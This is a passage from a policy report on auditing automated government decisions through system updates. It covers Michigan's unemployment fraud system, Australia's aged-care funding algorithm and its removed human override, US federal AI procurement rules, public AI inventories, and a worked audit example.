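Deadlines exclude many people who did not receive their notices. In October 2017, two months after the agency announced that its review was complete, a lawyer for claimants said that hundreds of cases remained unresolved (WDET, *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*, 2017). Some involved people who had learned of the accusation more than a year late, and the agency was contesting all of their requests to reopen their cases. People who appealed in time faced a state backlog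 that peaked at more than 26,000 unemployment appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

People rarely appeal mistakes in their own favour. It took an audit to find that Michigan had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, as reported in Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Auditors also found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time because it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. If an update made a benefits system too generous, appeals might fall, and the agency could mistake that for improvement.

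An appeal also decides only one case, without changing the rule behind it. MiDAS kept averaging wages while judges heard individual appeals. A senior lawyer at the agency had recommended against the if-then rules for finding fraud, but the agency used them anyway. Software changes could be slow even when the agency wanted them. In its reply to the later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said its ageing system and dependence on vendors hindered necessary changes.

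Someone who reviews a decision without the version of the system that produced it is judging a different system. Michigan largely avoided this problem because MiDAS followed written rules, which examiners could still read and apply by hand years later. Houston's teachers faced it from the start because they never had access to the method.

### What carries over to a model that keeps changing

Review after the decision exposed both failures. The lawsuits forced Michigan to produce its case logs and internal emails, and led Houston to admit that it never checked its scores. Federal reviewers found that Michigan was deciding claimants' intent without staff involvement, and the state auditor criticised its notices and its handling of returned mail. The Zynda settlement also covered people who had never appealed. These results are substantial, but they came from examining the whole system with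 the legal power to obtain its records, which someone appealing a single decision rarely has. They also came slowly. MiDAS made automated fraud findings for 22 months, and the director turned the feature off after staff warned that it was finding fraud too often.

Neither system was a continuously updated language model, so the 85% and 44% reversal rates do not show how often such a model would be wrong. Low appeal rates, missed deadlines and unreported windfalls are also problems for such a model, because they arise from the procedure and people's incentives regardless of the software.

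A language model's faults are harder to repair than a faulty rule. Once Michigan knew that averaging wages was wrong, it could look for the cases in which it had done so. A language model has no written rule that would help an agency find the affected cases. If the vendor replaces the model before the first appeal succeeds, the fault may disappear without anyone identifying the other people it harmed.

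Updates would also make it harder for claimants to sue together. The Michigan court refused to let them act as one group partly because their notices, wage records and the amount of human involvement differed from case to case. If MiDAS had gone through six versions in those 22 months, the state could have argued that the software version differed between cases too.

Houston's reasoning about secrecy applies less directly to hosted models. SAS kept its method secret but could apparently have rerun its analysis if the district had paid. Vendors of hosted models also keep the weights secret, but they retire old versions, sometimes after only 60 days' notice. A claimant could then argue that the retired model, like the controllers' destroyed samples, is evidence that nobody can test again. That argument would be strong if the caseworker had simply adopted the model's recommendation, but much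 weaker if the caseworker had written separate reasons from the original documents, because the claimant could challenge those reasons without the model.

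## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: when a change removes the power to override

A caseworker's own reasons help a claimant only if the caseworker has the power to act on them. On 1 November 2025 the Australian government took that power away from the people who assess older Australians for help at home. They still ask the questions and record the answers, but they are no longer allowed to change the funding level an algorithm sets. This was an update even though no vendor had replaced a model, because it changed what staff could do with the output.

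### How the tool sets a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire that assessors have used since July 2024. An assessor visits or phones an older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances, including some from 11 standard clinical tests. One algorithm then assigns a funding level in the Support at Home programme, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

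The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the funding algorithm in papers it released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm has three layers, applied in order: what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than another. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but not the equations for the third. An auditor with only the Rules could not recalculate anyone's level, and the department could perhaps change those equations without amending the Rules.

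The department developed the tool and has said it will keep reviewing and updating the algorithm. As both developer and deployer, it can't blame a supplier for failing to announce a change or keep an old version. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). ANAO calls the algorithm rules-based, so the same answers should give the same level on the same version, which makes replaying an assessment much easier than with a hosted language model.

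### An override button without the authority to use it

The department prepared version 8.1 of its assessment manual for release on 31 October 2025, the day before the change. The new edition allows assessors to override the tool only when they recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. For continuing help at home, they have to accept the tool's result. In its announcement, the department said that assessors should no longer, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4.

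The override function stayed in the software, which prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that fell outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

In other systems, an override is usually a sign that a reviewer exercised judgement, but an override of a home-care level is now a sign that an assessor broke the rules. If the override rate fell after 1 November, an auditor might think that staff had come to trust the algorithm, when the government had forbidden them to override it. An auditor who asked an assessor to change a test case could also be misled, because the software might allow the change even though the assessor had no authority to make it.

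The opposite mismatch occurred in payments to job seekers. In 2022 a change in the law gave staff more discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody coded this step into the software, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system kept cancelling payments automatically, without staff considering whether to do so. The error went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023, when lawyers advising on another matter noticed it. The employment department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*.

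| | The law lets staff depart from the output | The law does not |
|---|---|---|
| The software lets them | A working override | Home-care funding levels since November 2025 |
| The software does not | Job seekers' payments, 2022–24 | A fully fixed result |

An auditor needs to check both the law and the software that applied on the date of each decision. For a home-care decision made on 3 November 2025, the audit trail should identify the Rules in force, the edition of the manual and the version of the algorithm.

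Formally, a person still makes the decision, because an official called an assessment delegate approves the funding level. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of this approval was if the delegate couldn't change the level. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the delegate is a "check and balance" who confirms that the assessor has completed the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. She described the decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person.

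That checks the answers and could catch a wrong entry about someone's mobility, but it does not check the result. The UK regulator's draft guidance requires a reviewer to have authority to change the outcome and does not count data entry as involvement in the decision, so the same arrangement would probably count as solely automated in Britain.

### What the trials tested

Officials told the hearing that work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors questioned actors playing older people. Assessors in that trial could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

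The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the national trial's data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would operate alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's money, and said the option of leaving the final decision to a human was an important consideration in their review. The review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human.

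The review shows that the trial data could provide little support for the later arrangement, because the consultants had assumed a safeguard that the government then removed. The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them, and very few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. The review doesn't show that the algorithm performs badly.

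Accounts of how the algorithm was tested conflict. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that senators learned the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. The department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Both may be accurate, because assessors tried out the questions and supplied the data, but apparently nobody tested the final algorithm with the override removed.

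At the hearing, officials said the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, but they did not name who made the decision. Yet early guidance had promised assessors an override, and Liao reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before withdrawing it. Internal emails show officials still discussing example cases for the guidance on 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the change.

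### What the review requests show

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
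| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Missing from the breakdown | 65 | 11% |

The 132 changed decisions are 13% of all requests, 22% of finalised requests, and 59% of requests in which the reviewer affirmed or changed the decision, but none of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate.

Few people asked for a review, and as in Michigan, those who did are unlikely to be typical. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, at least 117,000 took place in the seven months, and fewer than 1% led to a request. The department said an earlier count covered decisions by assessment organisations, so some requests may not have been about a funding level. A decision could also have changed because of new evidence. The figures don't show why 215 people withdrew their requests. Some may have obtained a new assessment, and others may have given up.

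It is also unclear what the reviewers could change. The department told assessors that the Rules do not allow a level different from the algorithm's. If the Rules also bind the reviewers, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer and run the algorithm again, but cannot reject the new result. "Affirmed" would then mean that the algorithm had processed accurate answers as designed. The 92 could include a person whose level was far too low for their needs, and readers could not tell from the statistics.

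Early figures can also be misleading. Officials told the Senate hearing that 24 of 181 finalised reviews (13%) had led to a different decision. The share was about 25% among the 425 reviews finalised between then and early June. One possible reason for the difference is that invalid and withdrawn requests take less time to close.

To estimate the error rate, the department would need a random sample of all assessments, including those that nobody challenged. The New South Wales Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* similarly advises agencies to regularly set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. If two clinicians assessed each person in the sample without seeing the algorithm's result, the department would also learn how often clinicians disagree with each other.

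### Consistency and judgement

The government removed the override because it thought human assessors disagreed too much. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of the packages assessors approved were at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Some people received more than they needed, and A$4 billion in unspent funds built up. Because the budget is limited, a generous decision for one person can make someone else wait longer.

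An override could bring those differences back if assessors in some places used it more freely. But the regional figures do not show how much of the gap came from the assessors, since some regions may have frailer populations. An algorithm can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it underestimates the needs of everyone with a particular illness.

Critics can point to cases where this seems to have happened. The tool repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, and on 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a 10-to-11-month wait. An assessor in the room can see that someone is deteriorating quickly even if the questions don't capture it.

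Assessors can describe such things in free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose an assessor writes that the person's daughter, who does all the shopping, is moving abroad next month. The note can influence the support plan, which describes the services the person should have, but it can't influence how much money is available to pay for them.

The commentary in the Hindustan Times adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound, but errors in separate tests can also cancel out. Its stronger objection is that no public study compares the algorithm's levels with the services people turned out to need. The designers relied on experts' estimates instead.

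*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes the manager of Flexi Care, a home-care provider, as saying that 37% of its requests for higher levels now fail, compared with virtually none before November. Critics could conclude that the algorithm refuses people whose health has worsened, and the government could conclude that the old assessors agreed to almost everything. Providers also have a financial interest in larger packages.

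Whether an override would help depends on how well assessors use it. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm gives the wrong level to 100 of 1,000 people. If assessors fix 60 of those errors but wrongly change 40 correct results, the number of errors falls to 80. If they fix 30 and wrongly change 60, it rises to 130. A trial that gave some assessors an override and compared both groups' results with independent assessments could show whether it helps. The department does not seem to have the data to determine this now. Its officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

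### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman's investigation, which began in April 2026, covered complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The patients' group MND Australia objected that this scope risked missing the central issue.

In his report of 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson wrote that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

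The department had not enforced quality-control requirements in its contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of a Guardian report. This finding weakens the government's position, because officials had defended the system by saying that skilled assessors ensure the quality of the answers. It also complicates the case for an override, which would give more power to staff whose qualifications the department had not fully checked.

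The investigation provides strong evidence about the law, the records and the safeguards, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The government has ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

### Ways around the algorithm

The government has added ways to challenge a result without restoring the override. In June 2026 it decided to let assessors correct genuine errors in a completed assessment. If a second assessment gives a different level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). The department's guidance from late 2025 already let delegates request corrections within 42 days, so HelloCare may go too far in writing that no simple way to correct an error had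 existed before.

The manager can choose, but only between two results from the algorithm. This also gives an assessor who disagrees with a level a reason to revisit the answers until the result looks right. An auditor should save both sets of answers and check whether the second usually leads to more money. If it does, assessors could be finding real mistakes or working around the ban on overrides.

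Another pathway, announced in July, lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but wanted the appeal routes clarified. The Ombudsman doubted it was enough and recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

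A bill from the opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, would go further. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought their result was wrong. iTnews reported that by July the bill had passed the Senate but not the lower house. It had apparently not become law by late November, when a parliamentary committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

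If the power to override returns, the auditor will have at least three periods to audit separately: before November 2025, while there was no override, and after its return. Reviewers who have spent a year accepting every result may not start questioning results as soon as the law changes, so the auditor should test the reviewers again.

### After Robodebt

Another bill would give computers more power by letting them make "evaluative determinations" for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that automated decisions would be harder to review and called for much better safeguards. Under such a law, making a decision without a human would no longer be a fault in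 itself, and an auditor would have to rely on tests of the system and on later review.

Both bills recall Robodebt, an automated federal scheme that wrongly calculated debts for people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission that investigated it made 57 recommendations. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. Another was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

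The Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had complied with neither. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the results became binding and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a "black box model". Even if the algorithm is simple enough to check, outsiders need its equations to do so, and the Ombudsman said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box".

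Progress elsewhere has also been slow. iTnews reported that the federal information commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies that may use automated decision-making. Only four disclosed using it, and none had published policies on how they used it. The Attorney-General is leading work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. Its stated aim in July 2026 was "fair, accurate and transparent" decision-making, which is too general to show whether agencies will have to keep old versions of their systems or test reviewers after a change.

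### The date and version in a statement of reasons

The NSW Ombudsman advises more specifically that when an agency explains an automated decision, it should state that automation was involved and to what extent, which information the system processed, how the technology works in lay terms, and "the date and version of any technology". This guidance is for state agencies and does not bind the federal aged-care department.

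Suppose a woman receives a level 3 decision in March 2026 and learns two weeks later that the department has corrected an equation. If her notice identifies the version of the algorithm, she can tell whether her decision used the old equation and ask the department to run her saved answers on both versions. If the corrected version gives level 4, she has specific evidence for a review. An advocate with 50 similar notices could find out whether the complaints come from one version. If the notice didn't identify the version, the woman would first have to persuade the department to tell her which one it used, while the 28-day limit for requesting a review was running.

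The version is useful only if the department has kept the old algorithm and her answers, and it would not tell her what the assessor thought. The NSW Ombudsman says a human decision-maker may need the authority and practical ability to override a system. A statement of reasons could also record whether the assessor had these. The woman's statement might say that the assessor considered level 3 too low but had no power to change it. She could then use the assessor's opinion in her review, or show it to the people deciding whether to restore the override.

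## United States procurement: contract terms and public inventories as records of change

An agency can state its system's version in a decision letter only if it knows the version. Australia's aged-care department developed its own algorithm, but many agencies buy their systems, and the vendor then holds the release notes, the old versions and often the logs. An auditor's legal powers usually cover the agency's files but not a private company's servers, so the auditor depends on what the contract entitles the agency to obtain. Canada's right to test released versions likewise works only if the department writes it into the contract.

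### Two memos from the White House budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for US federal agencies. On 3 April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, and must complete and periodically update an impact assessment. According to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*, the agency must also monitor the system in operation, train the people who use its output, and ensure human oversight in proportion to the risk.

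Agencies had a year to document that they followed these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement.

An agency that can't see a model's code or weights still has to test it. It can query the model and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. This makes the rule workable for hosted models.

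A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, but people can disagree about whether its output is a "principal basis" for that decision. An agency could say that its caseworkers rely mainly on their own judgment and that the AI's summary is only one input. An update can make that untrue. If caseworkers followed 80% of the old model's unfavourable recommendations and follow 98% of the new one's, the output has arguably become a principal basis for their decisions, although nobody has changed the paperwork. The chief AI officer may reconsider the classification at any time but is not required to.

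OMB's companion memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew or extend after that date. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. In independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. If the vendor runs the tests instead, it must report the results in enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce them, where practicable.

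These terms would let an auditor run most of the tests for hidden changes, but a quarterly test can come late. If the vendor replaces the model in the first week of a quarter and the agency tests in the last, an office that decides 1,000 claims a week will by then have used the new model on about 12,000 claims.

M-25-22 is much weaker on updates. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the previous version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. An agency can therefore comply with the memo without getting either notice or a right to roll back.

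The memo also exempts common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. If an office suite vendor adds a button that summarises documents, caseworkers could start using it on claimants' files even though the agency negotiated none of these terms. Neither memo binds state or local bodies such as Michigan's unemployment agency or the Houston school district.

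### A standard clause with deadlines

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026 and made some of OMB's suggestions mandatory. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a "Material Change", such as adding or replacing a language model. If an outside provider retires the model, the contractor must pass on the provider's notice within five business days.

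If a provider gives 60 days' notice and the contractor takes a week to pass it on, the agency has 53 days to test a replacement and retrain its caseworkers. With two weeks' notice, which some vendors consider enough for preview models, the agency would have one week.

A separate rule gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor can report only what it notices, and a more accurate model whose mistakes caseworkers rarely catch would not trigger a report under this rule.

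The clause also gives the government the right to run automated tests on the model and to suspend its use at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the model must come with "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system retrieves documents or works in several steps, it must provide a summary of its recorded steps through an administrative audit trail. An auditor could learn from this summary that the system never retrieved a claimant's payslips, but not whether the caseworker opened them.

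GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated logs as government data, which the agency would own and could export. The final clause excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the system's output, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). This change could remove evidence, so an agency would be wise to download the audit trail regularly instead of relying on a right to export it later.

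When the contract ends, the contractor must also permanently delete the government's data and any custom work, including all backups and the weights of a model it adapted for the agency, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy but could also destroy the only version of the model that can replay a decision still under appeal. An auditor should check whether the officer gave a written direction to keep that version.

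The clause covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature, so it would not cover a statistical risk score like Allegheny County's. It applies to new GSA tenders, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

### The terms an auditor needs

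The table compares the terms that would let an auditor follow a system through its updates with what the two documents provide.

| Term | M-25-22 (April 2025) | GSA clause (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test the live system | Required | Included |
| Advance notice of changes | Agencies should consider it for new features | 30 days for material changes, less when an outside provider retires a model |
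| Pinned version for a set period | Not mentioned | Apparently none |
| Old versions kept, or access for replay | Agencies should plan for necessary components to remain available | Apparently none, and custom models are deleted at the end by default |
| Change log | Not mentioned | Separate notices, which the agency could compile into a log |
| Right to refuse an update or roll back | Roll-back encouraged | Right to suspend use |

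Little public evidence shows which agencies have negotiated the missing terms for themselves. GSA's clause is the clearest case of an agency obtaining notice of updates, but it is too recent to show how contractors comply.

A right to suspend an AI system is a poor substitute for a right to roll it back to an earlier version. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a week with its system and 700 without it. If it suspends a faulty new version for three weeks, 900 claimants wait longer. A roll-back would let caseworkers return to a version whose mistakes they already know. Without that option, an official may well keep a doubtful model to avoid a backlog.

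GSA's first draft came closer to giving agencies what they need to test reviewers. It would have required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to provide access to a new model alongside the old one before replacing it, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, an agency could have run the same claims through both models, found where the new errors fell, and tested caseworkers on them. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires best efforts to provide access to the successor when an outside provider retires a model, which does not guarantee any overlap. What the agency now gets is essentially notice of changes. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the second draft had already replaced the term "change management" with "Change Notification".

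### Why vendors resist

A vendor can cheaply send the same notice to thousands of customers. A pinned version is harder to obtain, because keeping an old model in service ties up computing capacity and preserves its known faults. These objections are weaker for storing an old version without running it, which costs far less.

GSA received more than 75 comments on its second draft. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said the duties that would pass to developers of open-weight models were unworkable and asked for a phased introduction. Contractors had also expected to sell on their usual commercial terms, but the clause overrides those terms wherever the two conflict. For auditors, this is one of the clause's best features, because a vendor's standard terms could otherwise allow changes without notice.

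Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and contractors now pass duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The argument is sound for a developer that publishes its weights and may not know who uses them. If another company hosts the model, that company should bear the duties because it handles the data and can change the model's settings. But a contractor still depends on its model provider for information about changes, and Legal 500 advises contractors to require this reporting in their supplier agreements.

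### What public tenders could ask for

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, but it might not use that power to ask about human review. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) that tenders rarely turn principles such as human oversight into specific requirements, which leaves vendors to decide how people will work with the system. They base this on earlier research, not on tenders they collected, so the paper can't show how common the omission is.

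Their remedy is to translate each principle into a requirement, and then into a testable clause. In one example, a case-handling system must allow staff to override every recommendation, and it must log both the recommendation and the final decision. For systems that change, their list includes approval procedures for model updates, ways to tell users about changed behaviour, guarantees of stability for critical functions, and records of the model version. The example clause omits the model version, so an agency that copied it would need to add the version to each log entry.

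Abbasi and colleagues also recommend acceptance tests in which representative users work through realistic cases before the agency takes delivery. The tests would be most useful to an auditor if they were repeated. If the contract treated each replacement model as a new delivery, the vendor would have to pass the same test again before receiving full payment, and the agency would get new evidence about its reviewers. Vendors would probably charge more to cover the risk of failing.

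### Federal inventories that replace their own history

Contracts are often hard for outsiders to obtain, but the US government publishes a list of its AI uses. Most agencies must update their entries at least once a year. The entries describe what each system does and, for some systems, how people oversee it.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to follow individual systems through three releases of the federal AI inventory. The inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36. No identifier appeared in all three releases, so the researchers matched entries by name and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. They probably missed some systems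 that agencies had renamed or merged.

The most damaging change for anyone studying human review was the removal of two questions from the 2025 inventory. One was whether a system could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, the answer was no for more than 60% of entries. The other was whether documentation was available for review.

Reclassification also removed answers from the inventories, because in 2025 agencies had to answer questions about training, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact systems. Of 272 matched systems that agencies had listed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the high-impact category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and 18 of those entries gave none. Required explanations were often boilerplate. The Justice Department, for example, used the same sentence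 for all 32 of its entries.

Agencies also rewrote their answers. In its 2024 entry, the Department of Veterans Affairs compared its Nediser system to a trainee radiologist whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews. In the 2025 entry, the department wrote only that the system "always requires human in the loop". A reader can't tell whether radiologists still do the reviewing or the department only shortened the wording.

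The entry for Hurricane Score, which the Department of Homeland Security used in managing individuals' cases, changed more. In 2024 it listed false positives and bias as risks and described an established way to contest an outcome. A year later it no longer mentioned bias, described the score as "one of many factors", and stated that the law ruled out an appeal. The department did not explain any of these changes. It retired the system in July 2026.

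Many of the answers that appeared or disappeared between the two years reflected how a department filled in its form. For four questions that agencies had to answer about the same systems in both years, one department supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. An auditor who counted blanks could easily mistake a change in reporting for a change in practice.

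Das and colleagues identify four reasons why an answer about governance might disappear: the government dropped the question, the agency reclassified the system, the agency left the field blank, or the use itself changed. The latest release looks the same in every case. An answer that stays the same while the practice changes is just as serious a problem for an audit of updates. An agency could truthfully write "a caseworker reviews every recommendation" two years in a row while its vendor replaced the model six times and the caseworkers stopped finding errors. A yearly entry would not record these changes unless the form had a field for them.

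The inventory contains little information about the reviewers in any year. Agencies reported established training for the system's operators in only 18.1% of the high-impact entries in 2025. General office tools are even harder to track, because agencies now report them collectively. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot but did not describe what data any particular office gave it or who checked the results.

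The researchers propose permanent public identifiers, with links between entries that agencies rename, merge or split. The inventory would keep old answers visible and log changes to its own questions and rules. When an agency moved a system into or out of a high-risk category, it would state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Entries would also describe the conditions of human oversight, including what evidence reviewers receive, whether they can reject an output, and how much time and training they have.

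These changes would take less work than most of the safeguards auditors want, since the government already collects the entries. They would mainly record changes in what agencies report. Each entry would also need the current system version and the date when the agency last tested its reviewers on the system, so that outsiders could connect the reports to updates. They could then see, for example, that a system received a new model in May but its reviewers were last tested in January.

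### A dossier for the courts

An inventory describes systems in general, but a person who challenges a decision in court needs to know about the system that affected them. US courts usually judge an agency's action on the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasoning behind the action. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to that record. It would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every AI system the agency used in the action.

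The proposal also includes a "material-model-change trigger", which would determine when a system update amounts to amending the rule the system applies and so requires the agency to follow a legal procedure first. Under "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards instead of deferring to its expertise as such.

The trigger suits some updates better than others. Suppose a system recommends refusing anyone with savings above $2,000, and an update lowers the limit to $1,500. The agency has in effect adopted a new rule without telling the public. Now suppose the limit stays at $2,000, but a new language model starts to count loans from relatives as savings. Nobody has written a rule about loans, but the effect on some claimants is the same. A useful trigger would therefore have to cover changes in results as well as changes in settings.

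Caputo acknowledges that procedure is burdensome. A recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years and drew 700,000 comments. That rule was unusually contested, but a vendor may retire a model after 60 days, and no agency could complete even an ordinary rulemaking that quickly. Agencies would have to reserve full public comment for updates that clearly change who qualifies. For other material updates, they could publish the new dossier entry and its test results before the switch.

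Caputo expects the overall burden to fall, because an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. Updates reduce this benefit because each new version needs its own evaluation. In an invented example, an evaluation takes 200 hours of staff time and the agency makes 50,000 decisions a year. That is about 14 seconds per decision with one version a year and 86 seconds with six, which is still modest. With six versions, a small agency making 500 decisions a year would need 2.4 hours per decision, perhaps more than the caseworker takes. It would do better to share evaluations with other agencies or use a system that changes less often. It may also lack the staff to do evaluations, since the federal government has been cutting its expert workforce while adopting AI.

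Vendor secrecy is a smaller obstacle to the dossier than it was to Houston's teachers, at least if the dossier contains version numbers, dates and test results rather than weights or code. Vendors may still object to publishing poor results. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing "internally" how the vendor tests its system and the results. That wording does not cover disclosure to a claimant or a court. An agency that wants to put the dossier in the administrative record therefore needs a contract term that allows it, with a judge deciding any dispute about what the claimant may see.

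If courts deferred to audits, agencies would have a strong reason to test their systems, but this deference could also protect bad decisions. An agency might audit a model in January, replace it in March and ask a court in June to defer to the January audit. Courts could prevent this by deferring only when the audit covered the version used in the challenged decision. They would also have to ask whether the audit had tested the caseworkers as well as the model.

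## How an audit can follow each version: a worked example

An audit of both the AI version behind a decision and the people who reviewed it needs evidence from the vendor, the agency and the auditor's own tests. The agency in this example and all its figures are invented. It decides 120,000 housing-benefit claims a year. A hosted language model summarises each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and one of 40 caseworkers makes the decision. In January, an auditor from the national audit office starts examining the previous calendar year.

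### Building the timeline

The auditor collects the vendor's release notes and retirement notices, along with the agency's change log. The agency submits the same 250 old claims to the system every week and uses a statistical test to check whether the answers have shifted.

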